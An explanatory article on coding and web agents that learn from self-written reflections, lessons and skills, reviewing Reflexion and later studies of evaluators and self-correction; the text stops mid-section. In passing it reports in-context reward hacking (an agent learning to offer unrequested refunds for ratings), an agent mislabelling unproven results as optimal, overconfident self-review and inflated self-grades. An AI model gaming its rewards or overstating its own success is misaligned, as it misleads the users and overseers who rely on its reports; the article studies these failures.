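# Agents that write their own lessons, reflections and skill libraries

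## What it means for an agent to learn from its own notes

A language model is a program that predicts what text should follow a given text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around it carries out the action and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to propose the next action. Coding agents, for example, search a software project's files, edit them, run its tests and try again when a test fails.

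Some agents improve with practice, without retraining the model. After a task, the agent writes down what went wrong, a piece of general advice, or a small program that worked, and it reads these notes before later tasks. Researchers usually call such systems "self-evolving agents", a term that also covers agents whose models are retrained.

### Why an agent needs notes at all

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary use doesn't change them, and a model whose weights stay the same while the agent works is a *frozen model*. Any other information the model uses must be in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The window holds the model's instructions, the task, and the record of the work so far.

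That text does not last. Each session of the coding agent Claude Code "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic's documentation. Space is also limited within a session. Anthropic's engineers point out that an agent running in a loop keeps generating data that could matter for its next step. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory, which rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

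One remedy is to train the weights on the agent's experience. The other is to leave the weights frozen and store the experience outside the model as text or code, which *Hippo* (2026) calls "gradient-free learning" (gradients are what training uses to adjust weights). Most recent work on coding agents has taken the second approach or changed the software around the model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 108 published methods by what they change: 51 change the resources an agent can draw on (memory, skills, tools, context), 43 change the software that organises its work, and 14 change the weights. It also catalogues 14 products and finds none with publicly documented weight updates from a user's own projects. Its explanation is mostly practical. A person can open a note, limit it to one project and delete it, whereas restoring an earlier set of weights undoes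 every change in the later one.

### The loop and its two formulas

In an invented example, a company's coding agent has to write a script that loads orders.csv, one of the spreadsheets where the British office keeps its orders. One row has the date 03/04/2025, meaning 3 April, but the script reads it as 4 March and a test fails. Over the following weeks, the agent makes the same mistake with other files.

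An agent that learns from notes first attempts the task, and the software keeps the *trajectory*, a record of the attempt's observations, actions and results in order. An *evaluator* then judges the attempt. Here the evaluator is the test, which failed because the result was 2025-03-04 instead of 2025-04-03. In other settings it is a fixed rule, a person or a language model. The agent writes a note based on the trajectory and the verdict, and the note is stored in the agent's *memory*. Before the agent attempts the same task again or a new one, the software searches the memory for relevant notes and places them in the context window beside the task, a step called *retrieval*.

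The evaluator's score is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The company wants scripts that read dates correctly, but the test checks only a few rows of one file, so a script that happened to get those rows right would pass. This gap matters more once an agent stores what earned it a good score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it begins to offer refunds nobody asked for. This is an example of in-context reward hacking, in which a frozen model uses feedback in its context to raise its proxy reward without serving the real aim.

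Two formulas cover the loop. The writing half is

$$M' = f(M, \tau, r)$$

where $M$ is the memory before the attempt, $M'$ is the memory after it, $\tau$ (tau) is the trajectory, $r$ is the evaluator's feedback, and $f$ is whatever procedure turns these into an updated memory. This is a special case of a formula from Shao and colleagues, whose $f$ can update any of four parts of an agent: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Hold the other three fixed and the memory update is what remains.

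In many systems $f$ is a language model instructed to write a note, plus some code that stores it. Du argues that in a well-designed system this step also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes notes. It can also reject a proposed note, in which case $M' = M$.

The reading half comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*:

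$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

Here $x$ is the new task and $M(x)$ is the part of the memory that retrieval picks out for it. The square brackets mean that the software joins the two into a single input. The model is $\pi$ (pi), its weights are $\theta$ (theta), and $y$ is what comes out: an answer or the next action. (Shao and colleagues use $\theta$ for all four parts of the agent together. In the formula above it stands for the weights alone.)

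Some systems make $M(x)$ much more selective than others do. Claude Code loads its notes at the start of every conversation, whatever the task. Zhao and colleagues had their agents retrieve the three best-matching items at each step. Systems usually match by similarity of meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored items whose numbers are closest to the task's. But similar items aren't always useful. Du notes that someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not be the stored text most similar to the question.

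### Why behaviour changes when the weights do not

Writing a note doesn't change the agent's weights $\theta$. The note affects what the agent does later by becoming part of its input. A language model with fixed weights assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its input text, and adding one sentence to that text can change those probabilities substantially.

Put some invented numbers on the date example. Given only the task, the model writes month-first code 80% of the time and day-first code 20% of the time. With a note in view that the file puts the day first, the figures become 10% and 90%. Zhou and colleagues measure such a shift with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

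$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.10 - 0.80| + |0.90 - 0.20|\right) = 0.7$$

A value of 0 would mean the note made no difference to this decision, and the maximum is 1. Removing the note from the context returns the probabilities to 80 and 20, because the model itself has not changed.

The distance measures change, not improvement. The same shift of 0.7 would make the agent worse on a file from an American supplier. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the gain separately, as the updated agent's average score minus the old agent's on the tasks the update is meant for, with the same budget for both.

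In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the content of retrieved notes made agents behave less safely, while the added length had very little effect. To separate the two, they took the notes out of the prompt and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 37% of cases without notes, 51% with notes and 38% with the longer instructions. Four other models showed much the same pattern.

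The second formula also implies that a note has no effect unless it reaches the input. If an agent repairs its script for orders.csv but keeps no note, or keeps one that retrieval never finds, it will approach the next spreadsheet exactly as it approached this one. Zhou and colleagues insist on distinguishing between changing the program and changing the agent that writes programs, and a passing test is direct evidence only about the program.

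### Reflections, lessons and skills

Self-written artifacts, the things an agent writes for its own later use, come in three main kinds. A *reflection* concerns one attempt at one task. In the invented example it might run:

> The test failed because I read 03/04/2025 as 4 March. In orders.csv the day comes first. On the next attempt, parse the dates as day/month/year.

A reflection contains a diagnosis of a failed attempt at a task and a plan for the next one, and it is useful mainly until the agent solves that task or gives up. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early system that retries failed tasks with its reflections in view, usually kept one to three of them.

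A *lesson* is advice for other tasks, so it has to leave out the particulars of the case and keep what carries over:

> Do not assume dates put the month first. Before parsing a file's dates, look for one whose first or second number is above 12. That number must be the day, so it shows which order the file uses.

The note can stay in memory for months, until someone or something revises or deletes it. The hard part is deciding how far to generalise. After three failures with British files, the agent might have written "dates at this company put the day first", which fits all its experience but fails on the first American file. Some systems wait for more evidence. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares a memory that extracts rules from single episodes with one that activates a rule only after several episodes corroborate it. Du describes a similar step with a user's preferences, in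 which corrections on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February become the single record "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

A *skill* is a procedure that the agent can carry out again. It may consist of written instructions, but often it is code:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def parse_dates(column):
    """Convert dates such as 03/04/2025, inferring the order from the column."""
    parts = [[int(n) for n in d.split("/")] for d in column]
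    day_first = any(p[0] > 12 for p in parts)
    month_first = any(p[1] > 12 for p in parts)
    if day_first == month_first:
        raise ValueError("cannot tell day from month: ask the user")
    order = "%d/%m/%Y" if day_first else "%m/%d/%Y"
    return [datetime.strptime(d, order).date() for d in column]
```

The function searches the whole column for a number that can only be a day. If it finds none, or finds such numbers in both positions, it stops with an error.

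*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, defines a skill by four components, and the date function has all of them in some form. It has a condition for when it applies (a column of dates with slashes), a policy (the steps themselves), a point at which it ends (a list of dates, or an error), and an interface for calling it (a name, inputs and outputs). The survey separates skills from tools, which are single fixed operations that involve no decisions, such as writing a file. A function this small is close to being a tool, though it does decide which order to use. A growing store of such procedures is a *skill library*. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, built an early one out of short programs.

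Reflections and lessons affect what an agent does only through the model's reading of them, and the model can misread or disregard them. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that the agent treats its notes as "context, not enforced configuration", and that blocking an action for certain requires a separate mechanism. A skill stored as code runs the same way each time the agent calls it, so a good skill is more dependable than good advice, but a mistake in the code also recurs on every call. The model still chooses whether to call the skill. A skill can also become outdated if the software it relies on changes.

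Papers do not use these words consistently. "Experience", "insight", "strategy" and "rule" can all mean a lesson. Many authors also borrow terms from psychology, using *episodic* memory for particular events, *semantic* memory for general facts and *procedural* memory for knowing how to do something. These categories correspond only loosely to reflections, lessons and skills. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), for example, classifies as procedural an entry written in plain words, "to cool an object, place it in the fridge, wait, then retrieve it".

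### Offline and online memory

Systems also differ in when the writing happens. With *offline* memory the developers collect experience first, extract notes from it, and fix the result before the agent goes to work. With *online* memory the agent goes on writing while in use, so the first formula applies again after every task:

$$M_{t+1} = f(M_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

where $t$ counts the tasks. Zhao and colleagues studied one system of each type: Agent Workflow Memory, which they ran offline, and ReasoningBank, which they ran online. Claude Code's automatic notes are online memory in a commercial product. The agent creates a file named MEMORY.md for each project, stores its findings there and uses them in later sessions, and the feature is on by default, as The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks* reported.

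With offline memory, the date-format agent might run on a hundred old spreadsheet tasks and then use the notes from those runs, unchanged, on every later task. People could read all the notes beforehand, but the agent would learn nothing from a new supplier whose files put the year first. With online memory, it could learn that format the day the first such file arrived. It could also store a wrong conclusion that day and act on it the next, and the error would affect the attempts that its later notes were based on. Du makes the general point that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps. The order of tasks also matters, because each update builds on the previous one.

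*Auto-Dreamer* uses "offline" in a second sense, to mean that no task is in progress. A separate model rewrites groups of memory entries between the agent's working sessions. The memory still changes over the agent's life, so it is online in the sense used by Zhao and colleagues.

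## Writing a reflection after a failed attempt and trying again

Reflexion is the simplest system that contains the whole loop of failing a task, writing a reflection, and retrying with its reflections in context. Shinn and colleagues reported large gains from it in 2023, and other researchers have since used it as a standard baseline. In most of their re-tests, they check whether the gains come from the reflections or just from the extra attempts, since an agent that gets twelve attempts at a task will usually beat an agent that gets one, even if it writes nothing in between.

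### How Reflexion works

The system has three parts. The *actor* is a language model that attempts the task. The *evaluator* scores the trajectory. The *self-reflection model* is a language model that reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection. On attempt $t$:

$$r_t = E(\tau_t), \qquad s_t = R(\tau_t, r_t, M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \operatorname{last}_{\Omega}([M_t; s_t])$$

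Here $E$ is the evaluator, $R$ is the self-reflection model and $s_t$ is the new reflection. The software adds $s_t$ to the memory and keeps only the most recent $\Omega$ (omega) entries, usually one to three, because the models of 2023 could take in little text. These equations expand the general procedure $f$ from the previous section, except that $t$ now counts attempts at one task rather than successive tasks.

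The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. In household tasks, the software resets the room between attempts, so the agent carries over only its reflections. In programming tasks, the actor also sees its previous program and the test results.

The self-reflection step is needed because a failing score doesn't show which action was the mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. After a failed attempt of thirty actions, for example, the model uses the reflection to guess which one was wrong.

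### One household task

ALFWorld is a set of simulated homes that an agent explores by typing commands. One task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers and six shelves. In a log from Shinn and colleagues, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where the list of objects included both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug, moved to desk 2 to look for a lamp, and twice tried to switch on "desklamp 1" from there, but nothing happened and the attempt failed.

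The agent then wrote, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It added that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there next time. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

Shinn and colleagues present this as a corrected plan, with the lamp first and the mug second, but in the log of the successful attempt the agent again took the mug first. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which the agent had seen and overlooked. Knowing that location wouldn't help in any other bedroom. The agent succeeded when it retried this task, but nothing in the log indicates that it had become better at household tasks in general. The same limit applies to all the main Reflexion results, since the agent always retries the task it failed. A different experiment is needed to test whether its notes help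 on other tasks.

### The 2023 experiments

Shinn and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-3, with two worked examples in its prompt, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The simulator only signals when a task is complete, so they triggered a reflection and a reset if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks, about 22 percentage points more than the comparison agent.

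This comparison was reasonably fair, because the comparison agent had the same rule and the same resets but wrote no reflections. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. In many of its failures it acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, an error that almost disappeared from the runs with reflections.

HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of them, the evaluator reported only whether the agent's answer exactly matched the stored correct answer. Reflection raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points, depending on the model and on whether the agent had to find the articles itself. Here too, the comparison agents retried at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model's output vary from run to run, but they never solved a question they had failed the first time.

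On HotPotQA, the agent gets feedback that would not be available in ordinary use, because the evaluator needs the correct answer and someone who already has it has no need to ask the agent. The next section covers how well agents correct themselves without outside feedback. One of the printed examples also raises doubt about what the reflections contributed. The question was about an actor from the comedy "'Allo 'Allo!", and the agent first answered, wrongly, with the role played by Gorden Kaye. The reflection advised searching for Gorden Kaye, but on its second attempt the agent searched for Sam Kelly, another member of the cast, and got the answer right.

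The best-known result comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, where Reflexion solved 91% against 80% for GPT-4 at the time. This comparison was much less even, because GPT-4 wrote one program per problem, with no tests and no second attempt, whereas the Reflexion agent wrote up to six tests, ran them, reflected on any failure and tried again. The 11-point gain therefore combines the effects of testing, retrying and reflecting.

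Two further experiments try to separate these effects. One used HotPotQA questions with the relevant Wikipedia text supplied, so that only the reasoning could go wrong. Shinn and colleagues first gave the agent its most recent trajectory to read before each retry, and then added a written reflection. Adding the reflection raised the score by 8 points over the trajectory alone. This is the paper's most direct evidence that writing a reflection helps, though the difference amounts to eight questions out of a hundred.

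The other experiment used GPT-4 on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

| Version of the agent | Solved |
|---|---|
| One program, no tests or reflection | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some working programs. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but its edits did not fix them. The experiment does not fully support Shinn and colleagues' conclusion that trial and error without reflection is ineffective on hard programming tasks. The gap between 60% and 68% is four problems, and no version of the agent simply discarded a failed program, wrote a new one from scratch and tested that.

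### Tasks where reflection did not help

The appendix reports a failure on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were unhelpful. They attribute this to the varied exploration that WebShop requires. In ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are possible, and Wikipedia's search works with a loose query, but the shop's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly.

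Reflexion also did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77% against 80%) on MBPP, another set of Python problems, because incorrect programs too often passed the agent's own tests. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, accuracy on HumanEval was 26% with or without reflection.

In each of these cases the agent lacked something a useful reflection needs. A rejected purchase shows that one product was wrong, but not which search would have found the right one. A wrong program that passes its tests gives the agent nothing to reflect on. StarChat-beta received feedback but could not use it to correct its mistakes. In the bedroom example, by contrast, the missing fact was already in the trajectory, and the model only had to pick it out. A reflection can select and reorganise what the agent has seen and add what the model already knows, but it can't supply new observations.

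### Separating the reflection from the extra attempt

Reflexion's scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a score of that kind rises with retries alone. If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an agent has a $p = 0.3$ chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving the task at least once in twelve attempts is $1 - 0.7^{12} \approx 0.99$, so its success rate would rise from 30% to 99% even if it learned nothing. Real agents gain less from retrying alone because they fail some tasks nearly every time, and a good reflection could make a real difference on those tasks. An agent that uses reflections should therefore be compared with one that gets the same number of attempts without them.

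Researchers had run similar comparisons well before the current models. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) paired a model with a checker that always judges correctly, and tested it on planning, graph colouring and the Game of 24 (a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24). Repeating the original question until the checker accepted an answer helped about as much as telling the model what its errors were. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) compared methods at equal dollar cost. Each reflection lengthens the next prompt, so a Reflexion agent gets fewer attempts for the same money. Within their budget, plain step-by-step prompting with retries did better on HumanEval, HotPotQA and the Game of 24, though they expect Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget.

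Verma (2026) ran the most careful version of this test in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Three small coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, each attempted 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the software only repeated the request. In the others, it showed the model its failed program along with only a notice that it was wrong, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing before retrying.

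| Model size | Ask again | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

With test output, the smallest model scored 12 points higher than with no retry but 6 points lower than when it was simply asked again. Written diagnosis did better only for the largest model, by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points, and it took two and a half times as much generated text.

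Verma attributes the losses to *anchoring*, the tendency of a model that sees its failed program to make small edits to it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh. Written diagnosis weakened this tendency but did not remove it. The penalty was largest for the weakest models, whose first attempts were the worst to build on, so these results are a poor guide to the strongest coding agents of 2026. They do show that the choice of comparison can reverse a finding.

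### What remains of the gain with newer models

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave Reflexion and a memory-free agent six attempts each, both starting from the same first attempt, in *VRL-Bench*. They used small versions of recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and GLM-4.7-FlashX) on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of short tasks on simulated web pages. Reflexion did better in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark and worse in two. On MiniWoB the differences were between 1 and 4 points in either direction. On WebShop, Reflexion raised success from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 45% to 51% with DeepSeek, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM.

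The gain with GPT-5.4 nano is notable because Reflexion had failed on WebShop in 2023. The original explanation, that the task needs too much exploration, can't be complete if Reflexion helps one model and hurts another. But Bai and colleagues also describe a WebShop case that is consistent with it. After a failed purchase, the Reflexion agent kept an incomplete account of what had gone wrong and was still failing on its sixth attempt, while the memory-free agent tried a different product and succeeded on its second. A reflection can evidently keep an agent tied to its earlier attempt even when the agent no longer sees that attempt.

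They also reran two of the original benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini as the actor. On HotPotQA, the agent without reflections improved from 36% to 50% over five attempts, solving 14 questions that it had first failed, compared with none in the 2023 paper. Reflexion led by a point or two on the second, third and fourth attempts and finished at 49%. On ALFWorld, Reflexion finished at 76.1%, against 74.6% without reflections. The models and prompts differ from those of 2023, so this is not an exact replication, but the original gaps of 12 to 25 points on HotPotQA and 22 on ALFWorld almost disappeared.

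In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), models trained to reason at length before they answer gained no more from reflection than other models did. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, had to invent trick questions for a psychological test, a task with many acceptable answers. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and could not copy a published question. Pass rates rose from 23% to 44% after the second round, but simply asking the models to replace the failed questions worked as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. The third kind, a written explanation of the failure, recovered roughly one more question.

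Of 567 failed second tries, 85% broke the same kind of rule as the first try, compared with the 75% expected by chance, given how common each kind of failure was. In one case, o4-mini wrote that it must not copy an item from the test, then proposed a well-known item from the test, and did so again on the retry. The graders were language models that agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain.

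The best recent result for reflection comes from *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 current models on a harder programming task. The models had to write programs that solve planning problems, such as routing and packing, by a prescribed mathematical method. A language-model judge checked that each program used the method, and a separate check compared the result with the best known solution. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. A single retry with reflection fixed 94 of them, while a fresh start fixed 67. After ten attempts, the totals were 117 with reflection and 110 with fresh starts.

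One problem shows where the early lead came from. The task was to cut ordered lengths from as few pieces of stock as possible. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a program that used 87 pieces, which was the minimum, and labelled the result optimal. The task required a proof that no better solution existed for that label, but the program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated itself. The judge rejected the result and explained why. The reflection turned the explanation into advice, and the next program also used 87 pieces but compared that number with a proven lower bound before calling it optimal. Without reflection, the same model repeated the mistake in all ten attempts.

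The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had named the defect in this way, and in 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the solution was not good enough. This matches the 2023 failures, where a verdict without an explanation left the agent with little to work on.

There are reasons to discount the headline result. The agent that started afresh saw neither the judge's explanation nor its own earlier program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of writing a reflection. Passing on the judge's explanation unedited might have worked as well. Claude Sonnet 5 also accounts for most of the lead: if its unproven claims counted as passes, the advantage after one retry would shrink from 27 tasks to 8. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved every problem on the first attempt, so they had no failures to repair. Cheng and colleagues say that reflection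 mainly speeds recovery, which is useful when an attempt is slow or expensive but much less so when an agent can easily try ten times.

Some recent papers report scores for "Reflexion" but test a different method, in which agents reflect during a single attempt and never start over. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025) reports that this raised GPT-5's score on ALFWorld from 46% to 53%, without worked examples and with a limit of 15 steps. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) added reflection to an otherwise similar agent and tested it with six models. On commands involving several devices, scores changed by about one point or less, usually downwards. On 25 cases of recovery from faults such as power cuts, they changed by up to about 5 points in either direction, which is within the margins of error for such a small test. Neither paper's scores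 are comparable with the 130 of 134 from 2023, which depended on repeated trials.

The quality of the diagnosis seems to matter a great deal. *BenchTrace* (2026) divides a reflection into three judgements: whether something went wrong, at which step, and why. Agents that got all three right were significantly more likely to avoid the same failure later. Noticing the failure did not predict whether an agent would avoid it, since nearly every agent noticed. Agents that found the faulty step but misread the cause tended to do worse. This is a correlation, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid. Still, it suggests that a partly correct reflection can be worse than none, and an agent usually cannot tell whether its reflection is fully correct.

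One response is to rely on reflections less. In their ALFWorld runs, Bai and colleagues had the agent write a reflection after every failure but hid the stored reflections from it for a random quarter of the retries. Success rose to 81%, about 5 points higher than when the agent always saw them. Always showing the reflections and never showing them each solved more than a dozen tasks that the other missed. Bai and colleagues then built VEX², a scheduler in which a language model lists different courses of action, such as buying another product or rechecking the options of the current one, and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² beat retrying without memory by 2 to 17 points in all six main comparisons, though the margin of error included zero for GLM on both benchmarks.

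## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Everything an agent writes about an attempt depends on the evaluator's verdict. If a wrong program passes, Reflexion stops retrying and submits it, and an agent that saves its successes stores the program as an example to follow. If a correct program fails, the agent writes a reflection about a mistake it did not make.

### Kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What it checks | Main cost | Typical error |
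|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the environment | Whether a program ran or a task reached its end state | Very little, where such a signal exists | A program can run normally and give a wrong answer |
| Hand-written rule | A symptom of failure, such as repeated actions | A person's time for each kind of task | Misses failures without the symptom and flags slow successes |
| Tests supplied by people | Outputs for chosen inputs | Skilled work for each task | Misses cases that nobody thought to test |
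| Tests the agent wrote | Outputs the agent expects | Extra model calls | Repeats the agent's misreading of the task |
| Language-model judge | Any text in its input, including the reasoning | One or more model calls per attempt | Accepts wrong work that looks plausible |
| User's rating | Whether a person was satisfied | The user's attention | Rewards what pleases, including errors the user can't see |

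The script that reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March runs without an error, so the environment gives no sign of a problem. The result also passes a rule that every order must fall in 2025. The company's test catches the mistake because someone who knew the format wrote down 3 April as the expected answer. If the agent had written the test, it would probably have expected 4 March, and the wrong script would have passed.

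Tests supplied by people are usually the best of these signals for code, but they are far from complete. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4o's programs on MBPP with the original tests and with a set 35 times as large. The score fell from 91.5% to 76.5%, so about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong.

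Users can report things that no test measures, such as whether the agent solved the problem they actually had. Their feedback can also mislead, as it did with the customer-service agent that learned to offer unrequested refunds because refunds earned good ratings. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that language models became less accurate when users simply expressed doubt about their answers.

### False positives from self-written tests

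Shinn and colleagues measured how often a program that passed all the tests the Reflexion agent wrote was still wrong. The rate was 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, which helps explain why Reflexion beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval but not on MBPP.

These percentages are shares of the programs that *passed*. The more common definition of a false positive rate is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which can be much higher when most programs are correct. Shinn and colleagues also report that 40% of the programs that failed the agent's tests on HumanEval, and 59% on MBPP, were in fact correct. If all these rates apply to the agent's first programs, 80% of which were correct, then 100 programs divide roughly as follows:

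| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 67 | 71 |
| Correct but failed | 13 | 9 |
| Wrong but passed | 1 | 13 |
| Wrong and failed | 19 | 7 |

On this reconstruction, about two thirds of the incorrect MBPP programs passed, and more than half of the programs that failed were correct.

Shinn and colleagues considered a false alarm less serious than a false positive, because the model may identify the test as faulty and keep its program, whereas a false positive ends the loop. But models don't reliably recover from false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they struggled on HumanEval and MBPP when revising programs in response to tests they had written themselves, though the method showed promise on harder competition problems. They attribute the difficulty to wrong test verdicts and the models' trouble identifying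 them. Showing a model the values of its variables as the program ran, with no pass or fail verdict, gave better results on both easy and hard problems.

Newer coding agents also often seem to use their tests to look at what a program does. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at fixing reported problems in real Python projects. The agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models also differ in general ability, the researchers instructed four models to write more or fewer test files than usual. This changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically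 significant. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result does not mean that testing is useless.

### Can a model judge its own answer?

Where there are no tests, the cheapest evaluator is the model itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. They then repeated the experiment with an answer key, which stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy over up to two rounds was:

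| Benchmark | First answer | After two reviews, no key | Reviews with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| HotPotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Reviewing answers raises accuracy only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. With an answer key, it can't spoil any, because the software never asks the model to reconsider a correct answer. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's gains on reasoning tasks depended on such a key. Without one, the models could not reliably identify which answers needed changing. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, because the wrong options there are often loosely relevant and being asked to review its answer made the model more likely to switch to one of them.

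*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested similar reviews on five newer models and found gains on most benchmarks. The largest gains were on satisfiability problems, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Mistral Large changed 32.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.1% from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 35% to 65%.

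The numbers of fixed and spoiled answers were much closer on questions without an easy check. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10.6% and spoiled 9.3%. Stav and colleagues did not compare a review with other uses of the same computation, such as voting among several fresh answers. Huang and colleagues had compared voting with debate between copies of a model. When each method used nine responses, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

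A more capable model isn't necessarily better at correcting its remaining errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The strongest model's errors may have been harder to correct. Where an error appears also matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning could usually correct the errors in the user's message, but on average they failed to correct 64.5% of those in their own output. An agent may therefore grade its attempt more accurately if the attempt is presented as someone else's work.

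That doesn't solve the problem for long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave finished code changes to a separate reviewing agent built on the same model. The reviewer could read the project but had no test results. Over 100 tasks, the average estimated chance of success was far above the real success rate:

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
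|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers' estimates barely distinguished successful changes from failed ones. Given one of each, the reviewer assigned the higher estimate to the successful change only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate to correct for the reviewers' optimism would therefore not have made the estimates reliable.

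Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success because it looked like the surrounding code. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would drop the new field, and the change did fail. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed changes than on successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT, it lowered both about equally, which a simple adjustment of the numbers could have done at no extra cost.

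### When the agent stores its own grades

A wrong verdict on one task can affect many others if the agent stores it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study agents that save each answer along with a self-grade and later consult the saved cases. For memory $i$, let $r_i$ be the self-grade and $U_i$ the true value, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The self-grade bias is

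$$b_i = r_i - U_i$$

A wrong answer that the model marks as correct has a bias of 1. Asadolahi and colleagues say that a memory has an *Echo Gap* when two conditions hold:

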